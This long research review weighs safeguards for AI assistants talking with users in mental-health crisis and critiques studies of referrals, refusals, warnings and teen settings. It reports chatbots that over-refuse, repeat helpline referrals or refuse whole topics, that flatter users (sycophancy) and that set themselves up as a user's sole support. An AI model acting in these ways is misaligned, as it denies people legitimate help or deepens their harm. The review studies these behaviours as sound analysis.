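It is hard to say how often assistants meet this condition. In the survey, 32% of respondents had no professional or peer available during their crisis, 33% feared being judged and 26% did not want to burden anyone. The chatbot did not replace anyone for people who had nobody to talk to. Without the chatbot, someone who was avoiding a friend out of fear of judgement or of being a burden might have called that friend anyway, or might have told no one.

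Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). This pattern makes displacement more of a worry, and it is the reverse of what suicide prevention courses teach volunteers, which is to connect a person to help rather than become that help.

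Refusals can also displace help. If an assistant declines to discuss self-harm at all, the user may turn to a forum that encourages it.

### Resistance to being told what to do

People often resist when they feel pressured, which psychologists call reactance. Reactance is a popular explanation for the unfavourable results of the American anti-drug campaign, but the campaign may instead have made marijuana seem common by running so many adverts.

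Reactance requires a person to feel that someone is restricting their freedom. A banner that the user can ignore barely restricts it, but a refusal does, and so does advice repeated each time the user declines it. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended outside help after an average of 9.94 of the ten times the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it nearly always stopped the first time the user declined.

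Refusals annoy people. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants rated different ways of handling requests that raised safety concerns. A flat refusal scored 2.85 points higher on frustration than full compliance, and a refusal with an explanation scored 2.31 points higher. The user's intentions, good or bad, had almost no effect on how ethically appropriate participants found the reply. But frustration differs from reactance, in which the user becomes keener on the dangerous thing, and the study did not measure what people went on to do.

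### Reassurance in the middle of therapy

The most detailed evidence that safety habits can be wrong for the situation comes from tests of AI models acting as therapists. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD, patients retell a traumatic memory and stay with the fear until they learn they can bear it. The therapist says very little, sometimes asking only how strong the distress is. Telling patients they are safe, or getting them to focus on their breathing, interrupts this learning.

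BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions and 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In each exercise, the model had to challenge a client's unhelpful thought and suggest a more balanced one. A further 29 versions of these exercises included language of acute distress, such as a mention of thoughts of self-harm. Three other AI models scored the replies from 0 to 1.

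| Model | Exposure therapy: appropriateness in 175 near-crisis moments | Exposure therapy: flagged cases of inserted crisis contacts | Exposure therapy: replies containing "you are safe" | Cognitive therapy: overall score | Cognitive therapy: overall score with distress added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 2 | 34% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 83 | 37% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
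| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 139 | 42% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 50 | 2% | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Gemini also treated memories as current emergencies in 49 cases. It told a client who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. When the client sounded distressed in the cognitive exercises, Sonnet usually did the task but also checked on the client's safety, while GPT-OSS often left the task unfinished.

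No clinician scored any of this, and the AI judges disagreed about the central question. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. The judges agreed no more often than chance on whether a reply offered false reassurance. The count of the phrase "you are safe" is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a judge.

BN and colleagues emphasise a sharp drop in appropriateness at imminent risk, where three of the models scored between 0.22 and 0.33. But this finding is based on six scenarios, and the paper gives Sonnet's score at that risk level as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

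They also conclude that the same models fail in both therapies, which their figures contradict. Qwen and Gemini did poorly in exposure therapy and were almost unaffected by distress in the cognitive exercises. Sonnet was the best of the four at exposure therapy but lost 0.12 in the cognitive exercises. Only GPT-OSS did badly in both.

The title names safety training as the cause, but BN and colleagues did not compare any model with a version that lacked it. A small model such as GPT-OSS may leave a task unfinished because it is less capable. Some of what they count as interference also looks defensible. The World Health Organization tells health workers to ask about thoughts of self-harm when a client mentions them, and Sonnet lost marks for doing something close to that.

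Ordinary chat is also not therapy. Someone who types out a memory of an assault has not agreed to exposure treatment and has no therapist to see them through it, so a few calming words may be the right response. The study's result matters more for patients who use a general-purpose assistant to practise between sessions. An assistant that soothes them each time could undo some of the therapist's work, but the study included no patients.

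### What people in crisis reported

Ajmani and colleagues recruited their 53 respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit, in May and June 2025. Two thirds had used ChatGPT, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers call a positive step. They used a coping skill (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). Another 16% went to sleep.

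None of them reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One respondent grew more frustrated as the suggestions continued, and then went to bed.

This is weak evidence that referrals fail. Only four of the 53 said they had been actively suicidal, and more than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. The respondents had chosen to use AI and to answer a survey about it, so people who closed the chat and called a helpline were less likely to be among them. There was also no comparison group, so the 60% can't be credited to the chatbot. The frustrated respondent does show that the dark logic of the helpline banner can occur in practice, at least up to the point of frustration.

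Several of the same researchers go further in a commentary, *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). They argue that companies design assistants to avoid liability, and that a templated referral may discourage a teenager who is opening up for the first time from ever seeking help again. They want assistants to behave like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who learn to recognise a crisis, stay with the person and help them find a next step. The argument is plausible, but they offer no data on whether referrals have this effect. Some of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

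### Abrupt refusal as a possible harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that may follow when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. They suggest that a user who has been confiding in an assistant comes to feel safe with it. A scripted refusal then feels like rejection, often when the user most needs support. The user may feel ashamed or abandoned, and become less willing to seek help from anyone.

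Ni and Yang draw this idea from attachment theory, which concerns the bonds between people and their caregivers, and from the rule that therapists must not drop a patient without warning. Their examples include an anonymous post on the social network RedNote, whose writer felt distressed and alone after a safety warning interrupted such a conversation. They explicitly propose the concept for others to test. Nobody has yet measured whether, or how often, abrupt refusal causes lasting distress.

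Their remedy is also untested. The assistant would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the user's feelings, say plainly that a safety rule applies, offer two to four safe options and help plan the next step. The findings of *Let Them Down Easy!* slightly support this, since an explanation made refusals somewhat less frustrating. But the sample wording includes promises to take steps "together" and to carry on next time. These promises could add to the displacement for a user who already relies on the assistant in place of other people.

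### Too warm and too cold

The simulation by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues produced examples of both errors. They collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to severe harm, and used GPT-5 to turn them into 2,160 scenarios. In each one, a simulated user gradually slid into addiction, anorexia, depression, psychosis, suicidal thinking or violence. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely, classing 37% as making things worse.

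GPT-5-mini also described the main types of harmful reply. One group of 2,104 replies gave a lot of emotional validation but no guidance, and more than half came from Gemma. Another 810, nearly all from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, were flat refusals such as "I can't help with that". A refusal like this can be both too protective and not protective enough, because it refuses the conversation and offers no other help.

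These two groups together made up less than 6% of the 51,693 harmful replies. Far more replies played down the user's distress (18,150) or encouraged aggression (11,612). In one conversation, a user described putting their affairs in order, and Gemma called it practical and brave. So in this simulation, models mostly failed by missing the danger.

The study can't show that any reply made a person worse, because GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance and the simulated user deteriorated whatever the model said. GPT-5 also scored highest of the four models, with 87% of its replies judged helpful, but the judge was a smaller model from the same company, which may have inflated the score. The judge also rated refusals inconsistently. When the girl wrote that she had shoved her father, Llama gave the same flat refusal, and this time the judge rated it neutral.

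### Has anyone tested safeguards on real users?

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people in crisis to different safeguards. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research on young people, found no study that followed them over time to see how chatbot conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closest to testing this with an assistant. It had people talk to GPT-4o about either problems or hobbies. For the conversations about problems, it randomly gave half the participants a version with hidden safety instructions based on methods from psychological therapy, and the other half a version with minimal hidden safety instructions. The safety prompt led to slightly less advice per conversation, but made no detectable difference to how often people followed the advice, or to their wellbeing on the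 day or two to three weeks later.

The advice also does not seem to have harmed a subgroup in a way that the averages would miss. In each version of the chat, about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. The rate was similar among people who had only talked about hobbies, so most of this worsening would probably have happened anyway.

Still, the trial tested a mild safeguard under mild conditions. The participants came from the general population, had one conversation each and mostly discussed everyday problems. A separate filter removed harmful replies in every group. Without that filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received a harmful reply, so the safety prompt had very little to prevent. The trial provides almost no evidence about refusals or crisis referrals.

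### Harm from too little protection

Assistants and other chatbots have also protected people too little, and the harm in the known cases is far worse than frustration. In one of the 18 cases behind the simulation, a 13-year-old American girl repeatedly told a character on the companion app Character.AI that she was thinking of suicide. According to the lawsuit that followed, the chatbot's replies were sympathetic but never directed her to help. She died in November 2023. In another case, a 16-year-old boy confided in ChatGPT for months before his suicide, and his family holds ChatGPT partly responsible. Warmth without any protection did not keep these teenagers safe, though cases like these can't show what would have happened without the chatbots.

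Early tests found the same weakness. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study of 29 commercial chatbots, none of which gave an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. In the systematic review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, 21 of 27 studies reported poor detection of crises. The review also describes a study in which safeguards harmed users by cutting off therapeutic conversations at critical moments. The 21 studies do not prove that missed crises are more common than harm from safeguards, because researchers have looked much harder for missed crises.

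The first reply has improved much since then. In September 2026, all 17 chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and they did so in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. But once the user said no, eight of the 17 dropped the recommendation straight away in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

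A chatbot can also withdraw as the danger to a user grows. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes this in OLMo 2, an open model, though the study tested only five of the 5,040 orders in which a user could reveal seven risk factors.

Counting known cases can't settle whether assistants do more harm by protecting too much or too little. A death after months of conversation without safeguards leaves a chat log, a grieving family and sometimes a lawsuit, but nobody is likely to find out if a user feels dismissed when the assistant gives a helpline number and never mentions the subject again.

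## What should an assistant do for every user?

An assistant usually knows nothing about someone who sends a first message, so any protection it adds at that point is universal. If only about 0.15% of users are at risk, the decision rule allows universal protection only when *h*, the average harm to everyone else, is very small.

A universal measure should take almost no time or effort from the reader, do no noticeable harm to people who didn't need it, and work without having to identify who is at risk. It should also not hurt the people most at risk, which the rule alone doesn't guarantee because it considers only average effects. A clinician who suspects that debriefing upsets very tense patients can exclude them, but an assistant can't do this if it treats everyone alike.

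A measure could meet all these conditions and still be useless, so there should be some evidence of benefit too.

### Accurate answers that do not flatter

AI models tend to agree with users and praise them even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. Flattery also made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet they preferred and trusted the flattering replies.

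Removing flattery easily passes the test because almost every user benefits from an accurate answer, a far larger share than 0.15%. Geoffrey Rose's reasoning also implies that removing flattery needs less evidence of safety than adding a warning. People at risk may gain the most, since a sycophantic assistant may agree with a user who writes that his family would be better off without him. This is an inference, because the experiments on quarrels did not involve people in crisis. The main drawback is for the company, since users like being flattered and may switch to another assistant.

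A company could instead leave the flattery in and warn people about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The table shows the differences from the group with no label, in standard deviations.

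| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Warning that it may agree with you when you are wrong | Same warning, plus the harm this does to relationships and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear difference | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear difference | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

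None of the differences in the last two rows was statistically significant. The warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but people who saw them were about as sure of themselves afterwards as people who saw no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit from the warnings. Before it began, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest, and the confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right reach 0.19 and 0.20. But an effect of that size would be a poor substitute for a model that doesn't flatter.

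### Safety facts inside the answer

In 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. It had trained older models to judge the user's intent from the request, then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge instead whether its own reply would help someone do harm. This approach suits a universal measure, because the model can usually choose a safe reply without working out who is asking.

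The model first learns three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests in full. If the details would be risky, it gives general guidance without them. If even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

In a second stage, each reply gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for safety and helpfulness, and training rewards their product. If a reply full of dangerous detail scores 0 for safety, its reward is 0, however useful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An equally safe general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most useful reply that is still safe. Helpfulness includes support for the user's wellbeing, such as a good alternative to what the user asked for.

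Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same when the intent was plainly harmless or plainly malicious. Human reviewers who were not shown OpenAI's rules judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

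Mistakes also became less serious. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5 is also more capable, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful without becoming less safe, but OpenAI was testing its own method. The prompts covered crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information, but the results have no category for self-harm. The study measured replies, not what users did with them.

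A safety fact passes the test if an ordinary person asking the question would want it, as with the reminder about other medicines that contain the same ingredient. But an assistant that adds five such lines to every answer dilutes its answers, which is a form of over-refusal.

Some requests will still call for a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

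### Refusing a whole topic

Refusing to discuss a topic with anyone fails the test, because it denies help to everyone with an ordinary question about it. It may not improve safety much either. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the model trained to refuse was less helpful and no safer overall.

Refusals that depend on the user's apparent intent are also easy to get around. The older model, o3, fully answered one technical request but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Banning the whole topic would prevent this, but a rule never to answer questions about virology, an example from Yuan and colleagues, would block many legitimate students and researchers.

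An assistant can apply a narrow refusal to every user. When it declines to give instructions for self-harm, for example, people with ordinary questions lose almost nothing.

It is harder to say how much over-refusal harms ordinary users. On plainly harmless prompts, the new training raised helpfulness by a small but statistically significant amount, which suggests that the older training had made assistants less helpful to these users. To estimate *h* for refusals, we would need to know how often current assistants refuse harmless questions about medicines or low mood, or give weaker answers to them. A comparison of models from 2025 on other topics cannot provide that figure.

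### Warnings and disclaimers

A disclaimer may not be a good universal measure, even though it takes one line and needs no detector. Bridgland and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that trigger warnings, which tell people that what follows may upset them, made people more anxious beforehand and did not make the material less upsetting. The warnings also did not reliably lead people to avoid the material. Most of them came before a text, picture or film, so the result may not carry over exactly to a line in a chat.

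Warnings about a specific problem might work better. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser tool that uses a second AI model, by default from a different company, to check each chatbot reply for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence or flattery. If it finds one, a small label appears under the reply, which the user can click for an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the tool for two weeks. Nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, and they found the labels clear and hardly disruptive. One participant began to write less emotionally after noticing how many replies were flattering. But overall, greater awareness did not lead to a clear change in behaviour, much as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

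Elangovan and colleagues also cite research on privacy and security warnings showing that people stop paying attention to repeated or vague ones. This matters most for the people at greatest risk. A user who has learned to skip the last line of every answer will probably skip it when it contains something she needs. General disclaimers therefore do badly on the test, even though each one adds very little to an answer. A warning about a real hazard in the user's question does much better, but it is a safety fact that already belongs in a useful answer.

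### Reminders to take a break

An assistant needs only a timer to suggest a break. The case for suggesting breaks rests on evidence that heavy use is associated with other problems. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot experiment with 981 participants, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

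Even if long sessions are harmful, a break reminder helps only if people act on it. No published trial seems to have tested these reminders in chatbots, and the results on other warnings give little reason to expect a large effect.

For most people, the harm from a break reminder is a moment's annoyance, but its effect on people in distress is less certain. A timer sends the same reminder to a student revising for an exam and to someone who has spent two hours explaining why life isn't worth living, and the second person might take it as a wish to end the conversation. A company could suppress the reminder in such conversations, but it would then need a way to detect them, and the measure would no longer be fully universal. Until someone has tested break reminders, they are best treated as probably harmless to most people and of unknown benefit.

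### Notices that the user is talking to a machine

Laws in New York and California, including California's SB 243, require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The idea is that people who remember what a chatbot is will be less likely to become attached to it. An opinion article in Undark (2025) also calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, instead of a single notice.

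Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disagree in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Since confiding tends to bring people closer, reminders that it isn't human might strengthen the attachment.

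They also worry that someone who is already isolated, and whose only source of comfort is a chatbot, may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they fear that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before dying by suicide. They don't want to abolish reminders, but they call for research on when to send them.

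The claim that most people already know they are talking to a chatbot is well supported. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which 98% of participants who saw no AI label knew afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. But people who sign up for a study are an easy case, and someone who is losing touch with reality may be less sure.

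The evidence that reminders do harm is much weaker. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This is evidence against the benefit lawmakers hope for, but it doesn't rule out the harm critics fear, because the participants were discussing a quarrel in a short chat and were not chosen for being lonely. A banner that stays in place is also easier to ignore than a message that interrupts a conversation.

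*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who are getting real support, and suggests that leaving open whether an AI has a mind might serve them better than reminders that it has none. An assistant can leave that question open and still be clear that it is software. It could say so once at the start, which prevents deception with almost no burden on the user, and again whenever a user asks or seems confused. Repeating it every few hours to people who already know has no proven benefit and might hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

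### How developers reason about everyone who might be asking

Anthropic has included a version of this population reasoning in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and conduct it wants from the model. Claude should imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and respond as if setting a policy for all of them. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains its reasons there because models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

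This is close to Gordon's question about how wide a group a measure benefits, but applied to a single message. It avoids the mistake of treating each user as the worst person who might have written the same words. Its weakness is that Claude has to imagine the senders because it has no count of them. If it assumes that one sender in ten is suicidal when the true share is 0.15%, its odds are about 74 times too high, and it will accept far too much harm to everyone else. A developer could reduce this error by giving the model measured base rates for common types of question.

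OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), the company announced a version organised around five values, two of which bear directly on universal measures. One is minimising harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

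These values conflict when a user wants to do something risky. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond if given relevant information or time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, but that OpenAI keeps firm limits for cases where people need protection.

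For universal measures, this approach favours information over restriction, because a refusal takes away a choice that a safety fact would help someone make. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Questions about medicines are often hard because details that help most people decide for themselves may endanger a few. The Spec is also a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

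### A question about drug interactions

Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant whether they can take a common painkiller with their blood pressure tablets. Nearly all of them are being careful. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% applied to this group, which is only a guess, about 150 of them would be at risk of suicide, and fewer would be asking for that reason.

If the assistant refuses, 99,850 people who are not at risk go without an answer. Most will read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. If one in 1,000 guesses instead and has a bad reaction, the refusal leads to about 100 bad reactions. If a suicide attempt is 20 times as bad as one of these reactions, the refusal would have to prevent five attempts among the 150 people at risk to offset that harm.

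So the arithmetic doesn't rule out refusing. But a refusal probably wouldn't prevent five attempts, or even one, because the same information is in the leaflet. The assistant would also lose the chance to tell those 150 people anything useful.

A bare yes or no works well for most people. But it may be wrong for someone with another condition, such as kidney disease, and it doesn't help anyone who has already taken too much.

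An answer could explain whether a combination of medicines is usually safe, who should check with a pharmacist first and which symptoms to watch for. It could end with whom to call after taking too much, such as a poison information service. Careful readers may need this contact after an honest mistake, and a suicidal reader may need it more. The assistant can include it without mentioning suicide or guessing at anyone's motives.

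The assistant can also leave out the amount at which the combination becomes dangerous. Careful people need to know the safe dose, and anyone who has exceeded it, or whose child has, needs urgent advice more than the dangerous amount. A suicide helpline is harder to justify here than a poison control number, because it is relevant to fewer readers and the rest would learn to ignore the end of the answer.

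On the 1-to-4 scale that Yuan and colleagues used to grade helpfulness, a flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice without an answer scores 2. A clear and detailed answer can score 4 with or without the line about taking too much, so a developer who wants that line would have to ask for it separately. Nobody seems to have compared the refusal, the answer alone and the answer with that line in a trial, so it is unknown how many people who had taken too much would call the number.

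## Should an assistant treat some groups of users differently from the start?

Advice to eat nothing until noon is harmless for most adults but could be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. Selective prevention would mean adjusting answers like this for a whole group, such as teenagers or people with a particular diagnosis. This makes sense only if the group faces a different risk from other users and the assistant can tell who belongs to it.

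### Simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

The most detailed evidence that chatbots are riskier for some people than for others comes from SIM-VAIL, a test published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used AI models to play vulnerable users and scored how nine chatbots responded. "VAIL" stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which behaviour that would be kind or harmless with most people worsens a particular user's vulnerability. Warm agreement, for example, can strengthen the suspicions of someone with psychosis.

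Three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 user profiles, one for each combination of five vulnerabilities and six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis (seeing threats and hidden meanings in ordinary events), mania (overconfidence, urgency and little need for sleep), obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment). The user wanted the chatbot to do one of the following:

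- confirm a distorted belief;
- give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something;
- become someone to depend on;
- play down symptoms;
- approve or help plan something risky;
- romanticise distress or an extreme state of mind.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to draw out unsafe replies without asking outright for help with self-harm, violence or crime. Each user talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another Claude model then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

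The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. They also did better when users only wanted reassurance than when users wanted to romanticise an extreme state, depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. Users with OCD mostly got safe replies, but not when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan.

The type of harm also varied. The problems tended to be stigma and harm to other people for psychosis and mania, and dependence, avoidance and too much reassurance for the other three vulnerabilities. A single change to a chatbot could therefore help one group and hurt another. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that more empathy might reduce openly harmful replies but make some users more dependent.

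As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. But a healthy adult who wants approval for a risky plan probably describes a milder plan than someone in a manic state does, so the scores may have been lower because the requests were easier to handle.

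Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. In 482 conversations, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were safer than in the original conversations, but only by about 0.4 points.

To check the AI judge, 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors did not agree very well on what counts as unsafe. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team gave overall scores to a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely. The doctors also considered about 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine.

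All nine chatbots have since been superseded. Newer versions mostly scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok, so the scores are probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. But Sonnet had also simulated the users, and AI judges were more lenient towards replies from their own model. When GPT-5 simulated the users and judged the replies instead, Sonnet's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest. The researchers also tested the models through developer APIs, without the extra safeguards that consumer apps may have.

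SIM-VAIL supports selective prevention less than it may seem to. Nobody told the chatbots that a user had a diagnosis. The vulnerability showed in what the user wrote, so a chatbot could have responded better by reading the conversation more carefully, without knowing which group the user belonged to.

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence from real people. In the study, 102 adults used role-play companions, which are chatbots that act as a character, for a week and then stopped for a week. The researchers grouped them by their depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start. The healthy group stayed fairly stable. The three more vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the companion, but their moods fluctuated more and some became more depressed after they stopped. Everyone used a companion, so the study cannot show that the companions caused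 these changes. The researchers also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who might have reacted differently.

### The same advice for different people

In SIM-VAIL, the chatbots replied to different messages from different users, so the test can't show whether the same reply is riskier for one person than another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. It used 48 questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask, modelled on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

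People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients.

The answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but the same answers averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The drop occurred for both topics and with all three chatbots. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores were 5 to 6. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health questions but made little difference for money questions.

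Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would close this gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, chosen either from professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safety or from chatbot users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. The two methods gave similar results, partly because the rankings overlapped heavily. On health, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average.

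The extra facts raised the score for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score for a generic user.

The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked o3's scores against those of experts. o3 may have judged the replies more harshly after reading about a client's debts and illnesses. The study also allowed only one reply, whereas in practice an assistant can ask whether the user has any medical conditions before it recommends a diet. The answer may be more informative than knowing that the user belongs to a vulnerable group.

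### How ChatGPT treats teenagers

Minors are the group that companies most often treat differently. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings for users aged 13 to 17. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI applies these settings to every under-18 user it can detect.

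OpenAI's age prediction system uses account activity, stated age and the general topics a user discusses. Its estimate can change, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one. OpenAI then emails the user. A company called Persona checks the ages of adults who want to leave the teen version, which can involve taking a selfie, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers them worthwhile.

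The teen version of ChatGPT has a filter that teenagers can't turn off. It limits content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and extreme beauty standards. The model should not use romantic language, suggest that it has feelings or take part in violent role play. Parents who link their accounts can set hours when the app shuts down and get alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, disordered eating. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that most families got little help from parental controls on social media, because people didn't understand or adopt them.

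OpenAI does not seem to have published how often its age prediction is wrong. Suppose that 5% of a million accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers, and that the system catches 80% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would move 40,000 teenagers and 47,500 adults into the teen version. More than half of the people it moved would be adults, and 10,000 teenagers would keep the adult version.

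Even perfect age prediction would reveal little about who is in danger. If teenagers were twice as likely as the average user to be suicidal, *p* would be 0.3% instead of 0.15%. Applying a suicide-prevention measure to every teenager would then be worthwhile only if *h* was less than about 1/332 of *b*, so the measure would still have to be almost harmless. The case for a teen version is stronger when a risk affects a large share of teenagers, or when they lose very little because of the measure, such as the chance to flirt with a chatbot.

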